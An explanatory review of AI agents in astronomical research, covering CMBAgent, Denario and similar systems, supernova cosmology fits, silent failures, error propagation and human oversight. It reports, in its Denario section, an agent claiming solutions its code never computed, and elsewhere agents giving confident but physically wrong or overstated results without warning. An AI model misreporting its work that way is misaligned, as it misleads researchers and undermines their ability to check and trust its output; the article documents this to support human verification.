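# AI agents in astronomy and astrophysics research: reliability, safeguards and human oversight

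## What do AI agents do in astronomical research, and why is their work hard to check?

Astronomers study distant objects by collecting light and other signals from them and comparing the measurements with physical models. After the observations, nearly all the work happens on a computer, where researchers clean the data, fit models, run simulations and publish the results. Since about 2024, some astronomers have been handing parts of this work to AI agents. An AI agent is a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) that works in a loop towards a goal. It plans steps, writes and runs code, reads the output and chooses what to do next.

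*The Last Astronomers* (Sokol, 2026), a feature for the journal Science, reports that astronomers are already using agents such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex to search the literature, develop code, write proposals for telescope time and sometimes solve the research problem itself. Alyssa Goodman's group at the Center for Astrophysics in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had tried for years to separate the motion of a distant galaxy's spiral arms from effects of our Galaxy's spin and geometry. She gave the problem to ChatGPT, which resolved it in a few minutes.

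*AstroGenesis* (Sahakyan, Khachatryan and colleagues, 2026) lists source classification, the search for anomalies and the replacement of slow simulations with fast approximations among the established uses of machine learning in astronomy. A trained classifier performs one fixed task. Astronomers train it on labelled examples, such as images of galaxies with their types, and it then assigns a label to any new image. Because the task never changes, they can test the classifier on labelled images left out of its training, count the mistakes and include that error rate in their analysis. They can't do the same for an agent, because it may write a different program each time someone makes the same request, and a good record on one kind of task is weak evidence about the next.

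Agents can also call classifiers as tools. *MAASAI* (Riggi, Ingallinera and colleagues, 2026) describes a radio astronomy system in which a language model plans the work and delegates measurement to specialised software and trained models. When sorting radio sources by shape, the system scored 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false identifications, while a general-purpose commercial model scored 0.37.

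### From an archive file to a published number

The share of dark energy in the universe, written ΩΛ, is a convenient example because both people and agents have estimated it from the same supernovae. Dark energy is the name for whatever makes the expansion of the universe speed up. The estimates use Type Ia supernovae, exploding stars that reach nearly the same true brightness, so a fainter one is generally farther away. Astronomers compare each supernova's distance with its redshift, the amount by which the expansion has stretched its light.

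*The Hubble Space Telescope Cluster Supernova Survey* (Suzuki, Rubin and colleagues, 2011) assembled 580 such supernovae into a compilation called Union2.1. This took a good deal of judgement before anyone fitted a model. In its own survey of 25 distant galaxy clusters, the team classed 20 supernovae as Type Ia, with varying confidence, and 14 passed the cuts for the cosmological analysis. The team also corrected the calibration of one of Hubble's cameras and allowed for a recently discovered link between a supernova's brightness and the mass of its host galaxy. Astronomers call the whole chain from raw data to published number a pipeline.

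In *Open Source Planning & Control System with Language Agents for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Xu, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) gave CMBAgent, a team of language-model agents for cosmology, a public file with one row per supernova. Each row lists the supernova's redshift, its distance modulus and the error on that modulus. The distance modulus is a logarithmic measure of distance, μ = 5 log₁₀(d / 10 parsecs), so a supernova ten times further away has a modulus larger by 5. The agents' plan follows the steps a cosmologist would take.

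The first step is cleaning, in which the code reads the table, drops missing values and looks for outliers. The plan also requires a decision about an extra column, which gives the probability that the supernova is in a low-mass galaxy. Choosing whether to ignore that column, use it as a weight or use it to pick a subsample is already a scientific decision.

Next comes a model that predicts a distance for each redshift. In the standard model of cosmology, with no curvature of space, the prediction is

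d(z) = (1 + z) · (c / H₀) · ∫₀ᶻ dz′ / √[(1 − ΩΛ)(1 + z′)³ + ΩΛ]

where z is the redshift, c the speed of light and H₀ the Hubble constant, the present rate of expansion. Raising ΩΛ makes distant supernovae fainter relative to nearby ones.

The likelihood connects the model to the data. It is the probability of the observed data for given values of the model's parameters. If the errors σ are independent and follow a bell curve, its logarithm is, up to a constant,

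ln L = −½ Σ [(μ observed − μ predicted) / σ]²

with the sum running over all the supernovae. Parameter values that miss many points by several error bars get a very low likelihood.

The analyst must also choose a prior, the probability that each parameter value has before the data come in. A common choice is equal weight for every value within some range. Bayes' rule multiplies prior and likelihood to give the posterior, the probability of the parameter values once the data count too:

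p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) · p(θ) / Z

Here θ stands for the parameters, D for the data and Z for a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) describes the posterior as our updated knowledge of the parameters, which includes the full uncertainty as well as a best value.

Z is usually extremely hard to calculate. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids calculating it by drawing samples from the posterior. Speagle (2019), in *A Conceptual Introduction to Markov Chain Monte Carlo Methods*, describes MCMC as a way to estimate parameter uncertainties from a sequence of random samples. Hogg and Foreman-Mackey (2017), in *Data analysis recipes*, give the simplest version. The program starts at one set of parameter values, proposes a random step to another, and computes the ratio of the posterior at the new point to the posterior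 at the old one, in which Z cancels. It then draws a random number between 0 and 1 and takes the step if the ratio is larger than that number. Otherwise, it stays where it is and records the old point again. A step to a more probable point is always taken, and a step to a point 0.3 times as probable is taken 30% of the time on average. In a long enough run, the number of recorded points in any region is proportional to the posterior probability of that region.

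Successive samples resemble each other, so the run has to be long. Hogg and Foreman-Mackey recommend checking the autocorrelation time, roughly the number of steps before a new sample stops depending on an old one. CMBAgent's plan includes that check and discards the early part of the chain, which still reflects the starting point.

A histogram of the sampled ΩΛ values gives the posterior for ΩΛ alone, and the paper quotes its mean or median with an interval, usually one that holds 68% of the probability. Suzuki and colleagues published ΩΛ = 0.729 ± 0.014 for a universe without curvature. The ±0.014 includes systematic errors, such as a calibration fault that shifts many data points together. A quick fit to the file would leave these errors out. If intervals like this one are sound, about 68% of them contain the true value, a frequency that statisticians call coverage.

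Changing H₀, by contrast, scales every distance by the same factor. Halving it doubles all the distances and adds about 1.5 to every modulus. Changing the assumed true brightness of the supernovae has exactly the same effect. This is a degeneracy, meaning that different parameter values fit the data equally well. Rawat and Flek (2026) point out in *Plausible but Wrong* that these supernovae cannot determine H₀ without an independent anchor for the distances. The supernovae can still constrain ΩΛ because it changes the shape of the curve.

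### CMBAgent with and without a person

A multi-agent system splits a pipeline like this among several agents, each a language model with its own instructions and tools. *Multi-Agent System for Cosmological Parameter Analysis* (Laverick, Surrao and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version of CMBAgent, which was built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. A planner divided the task into steps. Retrieval agents passed on relevant passages from a store of papers and software tutorials, an engineer wrote Python code, and an executor ran it. Another agent summarized past sessions so that later runs could avoid the same mistakes.

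These agents could not send messages to each other directly. Every message went to a human user, who typed "proceed" or asked for changes, and the code ran only after the user approved it. The developers tested the system on a published analysis, in which the Atacama Cosmology Telescope team derived cosmological constraints from the way matter bends the oldest light in the universe. The agents' result matched the published one almost exactly.

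A year later Xu and colleagues replaced the person with more agents, about 30 in all. In the planning phase, a planner proposes a list of steps, each with an agent in charge. A plan reviewer criticises the list and the planner revises it, for a set number of rounds. In the control phase, a controller hands out the steps one by one. An engineer writes code, and a researcher handles reasoning and interpretation. Other agents hold the documentation of particular programs, such as CAMB, a standard code that predicts the pattern of the cosmic microwave background. After each step the system wipes the conversation and keeps only a stored summary of code, output and notes, which roughly halves the cost.

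When code fails to run, an interpreter agent reads the error message and suggests fixes to the engineer, which tries again. If a software package is missing, an installer agent fetches it. The session ends after a set number of failures. When code does run, the controller normally marks the step as done and moves on. The interpreter may notice an absurd value in the output, but Xu and colleagues describe no component that compares the result with an independent calculation. The plan reviewer finishes its work before the analysis produces any results. A human-in-the-loop mode is still available for simpler tasks.

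### Whole papers from Denario

*The Denario project* (Villaescusa-Navarro, Bolliet and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger system built around CMBAgent that can go from a description of a dataset to a finished paper. Its six modules exchange text files. In the idea module, one agent proposes projects and another, the "idea hater", criticizes them. A literature module looks for earlier work on the same idea, but it doesn't pass its report to any other module because the developers want a person to judge originality. The methods module writes the research plan, and CMBAgent carries it out. A paper module then drafts the text, captions and citations, and a review module writes a referee's report. With 2025 models, a six-step analysis cost about $2, and a simple one took about 30 minutes on a personal computer.

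Information gets lost along this route. The agent that writes up the results cannot open data files, so it relies on the numbers the engineer's code printed to the screen. The paper module works from that write-up and the plots. The reviewing agent gets images of the finished pages, and sometimes the user's original description, but never the code, so it can detect a coding mistake only if the effects are visible on those pages.

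For one paper, the team gave Denario 1,000 catalogues of simulated galaxies. The paper concluded that supernova explosions most influence the relation between black-hole mass and stellar mass in small galaxies, and that energy from growing black holes becomes the main influence in massive ones. The team believes the result is new for these data and says the work is comparable to what a student would do in weeks or months. But people guided the work by first running CMBAgent to improve the dataset description, and by repeating the analysis with better methods after judging the first ones too simple. Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues once found Denario claiming solutions that its code had never computed, and they say that a human expert should check every step.

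Two systems from 2026 leave the researcher more to do. AstroGenesis is for studying blazars, galaxies with a jet of fast particles pointing towards Earth. It finds papers, gathers observations at many wavelengths and fits physical models to them. Sahakyan and colleagues state that the researcher still has to verify its output. MAASAI can show the user its rewording of the request, its assumptions and its proposed approach before any heavy computing starts. The user can then approve, revise or reject them.

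### Plausible results without an error message

Astronomy attracts this kind of automation because an agent with an internet connection can get from a request to a result without a laboratory. Sokol describes astrophysics as already mostly data science and mathematics. Much of the data and software is also public. Anyone can download the Union2.1 table, the Atacama team released its likelihood code, and thousands of cosmology papers have used programs such as CAMB.

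Wrong results can be hard to detect in astronomy. A chemist can test a predicted reaction by running it, but astronomers can't rerun the universe with a different dark energy density (ΩΛ) or set off a supernova at a chosen distance. They can observe more objects or look for a second method, which may take years, and even then they can only compare one estimate with another because the true value is unknown.

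Rawat and Flek, who are more optimistic about the field, consider astrophysics particularly suitable for testing agents because it has well-defined models, established software and reference solutions. Their point about testing is fair. An astronomer can compare new code with a reference code (an established program whose output others trust) or have an agent repeat a published analysis. An injection test goes further by running the analysis on artificial data whose true values are known to the tester but hidden from the analysis, to see whether the analysis recovers them. These checks help establish that a method works, but a first measurement from new data has no known correct value to compare it with.

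When an agent's code asks for a column that does not exist, the program stops and prints an error message, usually with the line at fault. CMBAgent's retry loop deals with such cases. In a silent failure, the program finishes normally and gives a plausible but wrong result without any warning. Rawat and Flek saw this repeatedly when they tested CMBAgent on eighteen tasks, and they call it the most concerning way for a scientific agent to fail.

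Graduate students who tried to do original research with language models ran into this problem on a small scale. In *Can LLMs Produce Original Astronomy Research in a Semester?* (2026), one student reports that the models, when asked to put a table from a paper into machine-readable form, sometimes returned completely different numbers. Such a table loads as smoothly as a correct one. Another student found that the models built assumptions into the analysis without checking that the student wanted them.

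The statistical methods don't offer much protection either. MCMC will sample any non-negative function with a finite integral, whether or not it is the right likelihood. If a bug halves every error bar, the chain still converges, but to a posterior about half as wide as it should be. Convergence tests don't catch this because they check only the sampling.

The supernova fit has a hidden problem of this sort. Xu and colleagues asked CMBAgent for both H₀ and ΩΛ. The agents planned to finish by comparing the fitted H₀ with other measurements, the program produced contours for both parameters, and the developers counted the task as solved. The plot looks tidy, and only a reader who knows about the degeneracy will see that any H₀ from this file rests on an assumption made at some point in the analysis.

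So checking takes much the same expertise as doing the work. Laverick and colleagues warned in 2024 that language models often gave confident, plausible-looking answers that were physically wrong, and they thought their system useful only to experienced researchers who could spot such errors and step in. The problem remained in the spring of 2026, even with better models. Cecilia Garraffo, who leads the AstroAI group at the Center for Astrophysics, told Sokol that she had asked the best public versions of Claude and ChatGPT for an exact description of a rotating black hole in an alternative theory of gravity. Claude produced an impressive-looking paper, but when she read it she realised that it restated existing ideas in a roundabout way.

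Laverick and colleagues saw verification as the greatest obstacle to further automation, because nobody can confirm an agent's output without redoing the analysis independently. Their agents reproduced the Atacama result in 40 minutes, and the researchers estimated that an expert cosmologist would need several hours to do the same job by hand.

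## How does one wrong step change a published number?

A mistake in an analysis can shift the published value away from the truth, give it the wrong error bar, or do both. Cosmologists have a standard formula for the size of the shift. Amara and Réfrégier (2007), in *Systematic Bias in Cosmic Shear*, present it for weak lensing, the slight distortion of distant galaxies' images by the gravity of matter in front of them. They credit two earlier papers with using it and note that it applies to any fit of the following kind.

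The fit maximises the likelihood by choosing the parameters p that minimise its sum of squares, known as χ²:

χ² = Σₖ [dₖ − mₖ(p)]² / σₖ²

Here dₖ is data point k, σₖ its error and mₖ(p) the model's prediction. Now suppose an unnoticed mistake leaves a gap sₖ between the data and the prediction at the true parameter values, on top of the random noise. At the minimum of χ² its slope is zero in every parameter. If the gap is small, the predictions near that point change almost in proportion to the parameters, and setting the slope to zero gives the average error bᵢ in parameter i:

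bᵢ = Σⱼ (F⁻¹)ᵢⱼ Bⱼ

Bⱼ = Σₖ sₖ (∂mₖ/∂pⱼ) / σₖ²

Fᵢⱼ = Σₖ (∂mₖ/∂pᵢ)(∂mₖ/∂pⱼ) / σₖ²

The derivative ∂mₖ/∂pⱼ is the change in prediction k per unit change in parameter j. Bⱼ is large when the gap looks like the effect of changing parameter j. F is the Fisher matrix, which measures how tightly the data constrain the parameters. The diagonal entries of its inverse, F⁻¹, are the squared statistical errors.

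Gaps with random signs mostly cancel in the sum for Bⱼ. *The Pantheon+ Analysis* (2021) reviewed 2,607 published supernova redshifts and corrected some by as much as 0.038, a large change for a nearby supernova. But the corrections raised redshifts about as often as they lowered them, and the Hubble constant moved by only 0.12 km/s/Mpc, compared with an uncertainty of about 1.0.

### A template that is 1% too high

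Suppose a fit has one parameter, an amplitude A that multiplies a template (a fixed curve with the expected signal at each data point). The true amplitude is 1, but a coding mistake has made the template 1% too high everywhere. At A = 1 the prediction is therefore too high, and the gap is −1% of the true signal. The formula gives b = −0.01/1.01, or about −1%, because a lower amplitude compensates for the high template. The result matches the data exactly as well as a fit with the correct template would, so χ² does not reveal the mistake.

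If the statistical error is 0.5%, the 1% bias is 2 standard deviations. A nominal 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the estimate, so it contains the true value only when noise shifts the estimate back towards that value, which happens about 48% of the time. Four times as much data would halve the statistical error, making the result look more precise, but would not change the bias. The bias would then be 4 standard deviations, and the interval would contain the true value only about 2% of the time.

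Amara and Réfrégier suggest keeping the bias no larger than the statistical error. This limit is fairly lenient, since a 95% interval with that much bias contains the true value only about 83% of the time. The limit tightens as surveys grow. Huterer, Takada and colleagues calculated in *Systematic Errors in Future Weak Lensing Surveys* that a space survey of about 1,000 square degrees could tolerate an error of 1% in the overall scale of the lensing signal. By their scaling, a survey of four times the area could tolerate only 0.5%. Researchers who suspect a particular error can add it to the model as an extra parameter and estimate its size from the data. Doing so roughly doubled the error bars in these forecasts, and it only works for errors that someone has thought of.

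The formula is still in use. *Shedding light on modified recombination scenarios with Rayleigh scattering of the CMB* (2026) derives a version for the cosmic microwave background. Sersante, Georgiou and Chisari (2026), in *Inverting Fisher biases for fast systematics exploration*, use it in reverse to calculate how large a known error would have to be to explain a disagreement between two experiments. They caution that the derivation is rigorous only for small shifts, although it can be a useful guide for larger ones. A wrong unit, such as the one in CMBAgent's output, can easily cause a shift too large for the formula.

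### Many steps and imperfect checks

The template example contains only one mistake, but a real pipeline has many steps where an agent could make one. Suppose an agent works through 20 steps and has a 98% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. (These numbers are illustrative, not measured.) The chance that all 20 are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so about one run in three would contain at least one error.

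Suppose a check after every step catches 90% of errors, and those errors are then fixed. The chance of an uncaught error falls to 0.2% per step, but about 4% of 20-step analyses (1 − 0.998²⁰) would still go out with at least one error.

The 90% catch rate is the doubtful figure, because a checker often shares the author's beliefs. Suppose the author mistakes a column of variances for standard deviations. A checker that makes the same mistake will recompute the likelihood, get the same number and approve it. If half of all errors come from shared beliefs and the checker misses all of those, it catches only 45% of errors, and about 20% of runs contain an uncaught one. Adding a second checker with the same beliefs lowers that only to 18%, but adding one that doesn't share them and catches 90% of all errors lowers it to about 2%.

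### A shortcut in supernova software

The best-documented recent case of an error spreading through astronomy involves a human mistake and concerns whether dark energy changes with time. In the standard model, its density stays constant. In 2025 the DESI collaboration, which maps galaxies to measure the expansion of the universe, combined its data with the cosmic microwave background and one of three supernova compilations. The result disagreed with constant dark energy by 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations (σ), depending on the compilation. Physicists usually require 5σ before they reject a standard theory.

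The 4.2σ figure was obtained using supernovae from the Dark Energy Survey (DES). Popovic, Shah and colleagues (2025) reanalysed that sample in *The Dark Energy Survey Supernova Program* and had to deal with an old shortcut in SNANA, a software package for simulating and fitting supernovae. Dust dims and reddens starlight by an amount that depends on wavelength and on R_V, a number that varies with the kind of dust. Since about 2013, SNANA had replaced the full dust law with a polynomial built around R_V = 3.1, the usual value for our Galaxy. The polynomial was accurate to better than 1% at that value.

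Later analyses used the same code to simulate supernovae in other galaxies, with R_V from about 1.4 to 4, and the polynomial was noticeably wrong at the low end. Astronomers use these simulations to correct for the faint supernovae that a survey misses, so the polynomial introduced an error of about 0.01 magnitudes, or half a percent, into the distances. Popovic and colleagues cite an earlier argument that the case for changing dark energy requires calibrating supernovae at different redshifts against each other to within 0.01 magnitudes. The shortcut affected the DES analysis and two others, Pantheon+ and Amalgame.

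Developers found the error by accident when they were adding BayeSN, a separately written program, to SNANA and compared the two. Validation on simulated supernovae was unlikely to reveal it because the same software generated both the test data and the corrections.

The first mistake had shifted the distances. The reanalysis also found a second mistake, in an input file, that made them look too certain. The calibration uncertainty came from nine variants of the supernova model, each of which should have had a weight of 1/3, but someone had rounded this to 0.3. The squared weights therefore summed to 0.81 instead of 1, and the original analysis understated the uncertainty from photometric calibration by about 20%.

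After the reanalysis, the disagreement with constant dark energy fell from 4.2σ to 3.2σ. The fall came mainly from a new calibration of the telescopes' filters and brightness scales, and a little of it came from newer background data. The bug fix, which corrected the dust law, increased the disagreement by 0.3σ on its own.

The Union3 compilation, a successor to the Union2.1 table that CMBAgent analysed, had a different problem. Supernova distances need a small correction for the mass of the host galaxy, but 1,092 of its 2,087 supernovae had no measured host mass. Hoyt, Rubin and colleagues (2026), in *Union3.1*, explain that the original analysis filled the gaps with a default of 10¹¹ solar masses for nearby galaxies and 10¹⁰ for distant ones. The nearby default was higher because older searches for nearby supernovae had concentrated on large galaxies. But most of the nearby supernovae that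 received it came from newer searches that scan the whole sky. Such a default doesn't trigger a software error, because it is a valid number.

Pantheon+'s host-galaxy masses for nearby supernovae were too low on average, so Pantheon+ and Union3 were wrong in opposite directions. Correcting the masses reduced the disagreement with constant dark energy from 3.8σ to 3.4σ for Union3 and raised it from 2.8σ to 3.2σ for Pantheon+. Hoyt and colleagues also report that an earlier comparison of DES and Pantheon+ attributed 0.024 magnitudes of their difference to modelling choices, but later work traced 0.022 of that to inaccurate calibration and a significant bug in the DES fitting software.

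The errors were real, but the hint of changing dark energy does not depend on them. In *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes*, Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026) left out the supernovae and still found a 2.6σ disagreement.

### Into later papers

Papers can continue to use the original version of a dataset after a correction is released. *Stable cosmology under flexible covariances* (2026) came out in November, ten months after Union3.1, but used the original Union3 alongside the corrected DES sample. *Testing f(Q) Gravity with DESI DR2 and Strong-Lensing Time Delays* (2026), which came out that August, used the original Pantheon+ release. For most purposes this won't matter much, because the compilations differ by about 1σ or less in the cosmological parameters. Still, an agent told to download "the Union3 data" could easily use the original version too.

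Catalogues spread errors in a similar way. The NASA/IPAC Extragalactic Database, which covers millions of objects, reports redshifts corrected for the Sun's motion. The exact correction multiplies factors of (1 + z), but the database added the redshifts instead. Carr and Davis (2021) report in *Improving NASA/IPAC Extragalactic Database Redshift Calculations* that this caused errors of up to about 0.001 at a redshift of 1. The errors were negligible for most uses, and the database's staff agreed to fix the calculation. Carr and Davis were concerned because averaging over more objects does not remove a systematic error, and at low redshift an offset of only 0.0001 can affect the measured Hubble constant.

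Other catalogue errors come from copying. *The Million Quasars (Milliquas) Catalogue, v6.4* (Flesch, 2019) describes how an earlier catalogue merged three objects into one by giving a galaxy the redshift of a distant quasar and the name of a nearby radio source. Flesch also removed a quasar that was "only an artifact of the literature". Its discovery paper, cited as "in press" in 1987, had evidently never appeared.

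When one result is used as the prior for the next, part of its bias carries over into the new result. Suppose the biased amplitude above, 1% low with an error of 0.5%, is the prior for a new experiment that is unbiased and equally precise. The combined estimate is 0.5% low, and its quoted error shrinks to 0.35%. A 95% interval then contains the true value about 71% of the time, compared with 95% for the new experiment alone.

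Emulators introduce errors into the model instead. An emulator is a fast approximation of a slow simulation, and any inaccuracy in it contributes to the gap sₖ in every analysis that uses it. The SNANA polynomial, which was similar to a simple emulator, worked well in the range it was built for, but people then used it outside that range.

Even fewer errors can be enough to change a result when they are in training data. Large surveys can't take a spectrum of every galaxy, so they estimate most redshifts from colours, using a method trained on galaxies that have spectra. *Spectroscopic failures in photometric redshift calibration* (2012) found that more than 99% of the training redshifts apparently must be correct for dark energy results to be reliable. Trying harder to get a redshift for every galaxy can make the results worse, because it lets in more wrong redshifts. For the Euclid space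 telescope, *Euclid preparation* (2021) found that 0.2% of training redshifts being wrong was enough to reach the maximum permitted bias at low redshift.

Citations can also change how strong a result sounds. Popovic and colleagues concluded that their data showed "only a weak preference" for changing dark energy, with odds of about 5 to 1. *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026), a theory paper, cites the same 3.2σ and the other recalibrated values as a "stronger, unified consensus" against the standard model. The compilations do agree better than before, but the highest significance fell. A reader who sees only the theory paper would not learn that the DES team considers the evidence weak.

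### Many groups using one model

The SNANA shortcut affected three analyses because they shared a piece of code. If many groups hand their analyses to the same few language models, they may likewise share mistakes. The psychologist Molly Crockett and the anthropologist Lisa Messeri made this argument in a 2024 Scientific American interview, *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process*. They compare science that relies on one AI system to a field planted with a single crop, which is efficient but vulnerable to disease. An error in a widely shared model can spread through every research field that uses it, and when fewer kinds of people work on a problem, they are less likely to notice a false assumption.

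*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces a more formal version of this idea to Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each user and still leave everyone worse off, because the users fail together.

Tests on forecasting questions suggest that language models fail together. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average correlation ρ of 0.68 between the errors of agents built on the same model. N such agents are equivalent to N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ] independent forecasters, or about 1.4 for ten agents. A market of ten agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent at 70.2%. Using models from different suppliers may not help much either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between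 their errors.

These figures probably overstate the problem for astronomy. When an unlikely event happens, even two perfect forecasters miss in the same direction, though neither has made a mistake. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) notes that if some questions are harder than others, models will tend to fail on the same ones even when they don't depend on each other. Whether models agree too much therefore depends on the baseline used for comparison. None of these studies measured how often two models make the same mistake in a telescope pipeline, and the newest models may behave differently.

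Even a much lower correlation would matter, though, because astronomers who can't look up the true answer rely on agreement between groups. The DES team could find the dust error because BayeSN's developers had written their own version of the dust law. If the same language model had written both programs, they might well have contained the same polynomial.

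## Can agents draw correct statistical conclusions from astronomical data?

Researchers can test whether agents draw correct conclusions by giving them problems that others have already solved. Rawat and Flek did this with eighteen tasks for CMBAgent. Fourteen require a calculation with CAMB, the microwave background code, so a correct run of CAMB supplies the answer. The other four require estimating physical parameters from real data, and the best available answer is a published estimate.

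### Fourteen calculations with CAMB

Three systems attempted each calculation ten times, for a total of 420 trials. The first was the language model GPT-4o-mini on its own, which had to write a working program in a single reply. The second was CMBAgent without CAMB's documentation. Its agents could run their code and try again for up to 50 rounds. The third was CMBAgent with the documentation.

A trial scored zero if it produced no output file of roughly the right shape. Otherwise its score was the product of two numbers between 0 and 1, one for the cosmological parameters in the code and one for how closely the resulting curve matched the reference curve. The average score was 0.85 with the documentation, 0.15 without it and close to 0 for the bare model.

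Rawat and Flek also sort the trials into four classes. In class A, the code produces no valid output. In class B, it runs with the wrong parameters. In class C, the parameters are acceptable but the curve is wrong, due, for example, to a wrong formula or unit. Class D counts as correct. About 91% of the bare model's trials fell into class A, where failures waste time but don't mislead anyone. CMBAgent without documentation produced valid output in 62% of its trials, but 47% of all its trials were in class C. About three quarters of its trials with valid output were therefore silent class C failures.

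With the documentation, twelve of the fourteen tasks averaged about 0.98 and the other two scored near zero. In Task 10, which scored 0.09, most trials left out a CAMB setting called raw_cl. Unless this setting is on, CAMB multiplies the strength of the pattern at each angular scale by ℓ(ℓ + 1)/2π, because cosmologists usually plot it that way. The angular scale is roughly 180°/ℓ. The factor is close to 1 at ℓ = 2 and reaches 100,000 near ℓ = 800, so the agents' curves were too high by about that factor. CAMB gives no warning, since both versions are legitimate output. An astronomer who knew the usual size of the signal would notice the error, but a later step in an automatic pipeline might miss it.

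The agents scored 0.02 on Task 14, which required them to calculate how well the distortion of the microwave background by intervening matter can be removed at each angular scale. They calculated the values correctly but then averaged them into a single number, although the task called for a curve. The documentation could not prevent either mistake because it doesn't specify the units or the final processing for these quantities.

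GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024 and is far weaker than the models astronomers use now, so the scores are a poor guide to current agents. But the benefit of documentation may well hold for newer models. *NNStar* (2026) describes a system for neutron-star physics that gives a language model a tested package of physics code and instructions. The system's developers tried models from six families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini. Without the package, the models sometimes returned nothing or misapplied the physics, though the comparison used only three tasks per model.

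The scoring is also lenient for work that feeds into a cosmological fit. A curve 1% too high everywhere would score above 0.99 for accuracy, and class D starts at 0.5. Yet in the earlier template example, a 1% error moved the result by two standard deviations. A score of 0.85 therefore shows that the agents usually ran the right calculation, but not that their output was precise enough to use.

### Four fits to real data

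For the four parameter estimates, Rawat and Flek used CMBAgent's full planning system and ran each task five times. They don't name the language model behind these runs. The score for each parameter is

r = max(0, 1 − |estimate − reference| / 3σ)

where σ is the error on the published reference value. An exact match scores 1, and anything more than 3σ away scores 0. The task's score is the average over its parameters.

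| Task | Runs with usable output | Score | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy from the Union2.1 supernovae | 4 of 5 | 0.97 | A value of H₀ presented as a measurement |
| Dark matter around the galaxy NGC 3198 | 5 of 5 | 0.05 | Masses that differ by a factor of almost 800 |
| Masses and radii of exoplanets | 5 of 5 | 0.73 | Different results from the same data |
| Galaxies acting as gravitational lenses | 1 of 5 | 0.00 | A ratio about 3% too high |

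The lowest score is less bad than it looks. When a galaxy bends the light of a more distant one into a ring, the ring's size implies how fast the stars in the nearer galaxy move. The agents compared those speeds with the speeds measured from the galaxies' spectra and found a ratio of about 1.05. The published ratio is 1.019 ± 0.008, an error bar so small that a 3% difference amounts to about 4σ and scores zero. The other four runs delivered nothing, which a user would notice at once.

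The galaxy fits were much worse. Stars and gas at radius r orbit at a speed V given by V² = GM(r)/r, where M(r) is the mass inside that radius and G is the gravitational constant. The agents had to find the mass and shape of the dark matter halo around NGC 3198 from these speeds, assuming a standard density profile:

ρ(r) = ρₛ / [(r/rₛ)(1 + r/rₛ)²]

Well inside the scale radius rₛ, the mass of dark matter within r is approximately 2πρₛrₛr². This creates another degeneracy, because data from this region determine only the product of ρₛ and rₛ. A heavy, spread-out halo can therefore produce nearly the same speeds as a lighter, more compact one.

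The published mass is about 10¹² solar masses. The agents' estimates ranged from 10¹⁰ to almost 10¹³, and none came within 5σ of the published value. In one run the fitted curve looked acceptable on the plot, but the halo was so spread out that Rawat and Flek call it physically impossible. One run noted the elongated contours that a degeneracy produces, but no run warned that its parameters were unphysical.

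The degeneracy can't fully explain the disagreement, because five converged runs with the same data, model and priors should all give the same broad posterior. But the run with the impossible halo gave a mass of 10^12.90 with an error of only about 0.06 in the exponent, far from the results of some other runs. The agents must also have made different modelling choices or stopped before their chains converged. A user who ran the analysis once would have seen only a narrow posterior and a decent plot.

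In the exoplanet task, the agents fitted separate slopes for Neptune-like and Jupiter-like planets and a break mass between them. The Neptune-like slope was near 0.60 in every run, reasonably close to the published 0.67 ± 0.05. But one run placed the break at 203 Earth masses, against the published 127 ± 17, and also got the Jupiter-like slope badly wrong. That run scores about 0.18 by the formula above. A plain average that includes it could not reach the published score of 0.73, so that score seems to describe a typical run.

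Rawat and Flek count another exoplanet run as a failure because it reported the logarithm of the break mass as 4.94, "on an inconsistent unit scale". If the logarithm is base 10, the break mass would be 87,000 Earth masses, about a quarter of the Sun's mass. If it is natural, the break mass is 140 Earth masses, which agrees with the published value, so the agent probably got the number right but labelled it badly.

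### Where the agents' Hubble constant came from

The highest score, 0.97, covers only the dark energy share ΩΛ, for which the agents found 0.722 against a reference of 0.720 ± 0.020. Their most instructive mistake was in the Hubble constant, which they reported in one run as H₀ = 69.99 ± 0.34 km/s/Mpc. Published measurements cluster around 67 and 73, and cosmologists have argued for years about which is right. A real measurement of 69.99 with an error of 0.34 would contradict both.

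These supernovae can't provide one, because of the degeneracy between H₀ and their true brightness. To see how it works in numbers, let m be a supernova's apparent magnitude (how bright it looks) and M its absolute magnitude (how bright it would look from 10 parsecs). Magnitudes run backwards, so a larger number means a fainter object. The difference m − M is the distance modulus, 5 log₁₀(d / 10 parsecs), and d = (c/H₀) · D(z), where D depends only on the redshift and ΩΛ. Substituting this gives

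m = 5 log₁₀ D(z) + [M − 5 log₁₀ H₀ + constant]

The bracket is the same for every supernova, so the data determine its total but not M and H₀ separately. If H₀ rises by 10%, the distance to every supernova shrinks by a factor of 1.1, and each should look brighter by 5 log₁₀(1.1) = 0.21 magnitudes. Making M fainter by the same amount cancels this exactly, so the fit is equally good.

Researchers who use these data normally allow for this. *Isotropy of low redshift type Ia Supernovae* (2017) treats H₀ as a nuisance parameter, a quantity the fit must include but that has no meaning on its own. *A model with interaction of dark components and recent observational data* (2016) notes that in a fit to Union2.1, H₀ enters only through the constant 42.384 − 5 log₁₀(H₀/100), and then optimises over it.

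The prompt in Rawat and Flek's appendix asks for a fit "with two free parameters: H₀ and ΩΛ", so the agents were following instructions when they made H₀ a free parameter, which the paper faults as an "unauthorised addition". The paper's better criticism is that the agents should have warned the user that the data can't determine H₀. The prompt was deliberately naive, and an experienced cosmologist would have objected to it.

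The paper is also wrong about where the agent's H₀ value came from, because something in the data was constraining H₀. Rawat and Flek write that the posterior "simply reflects the flat prior" between 50 and 90, but a flat prior over that range has a standard deviation of 40/√12, or about 11.5. The agent's error was 0.34, about 34 times smaller.

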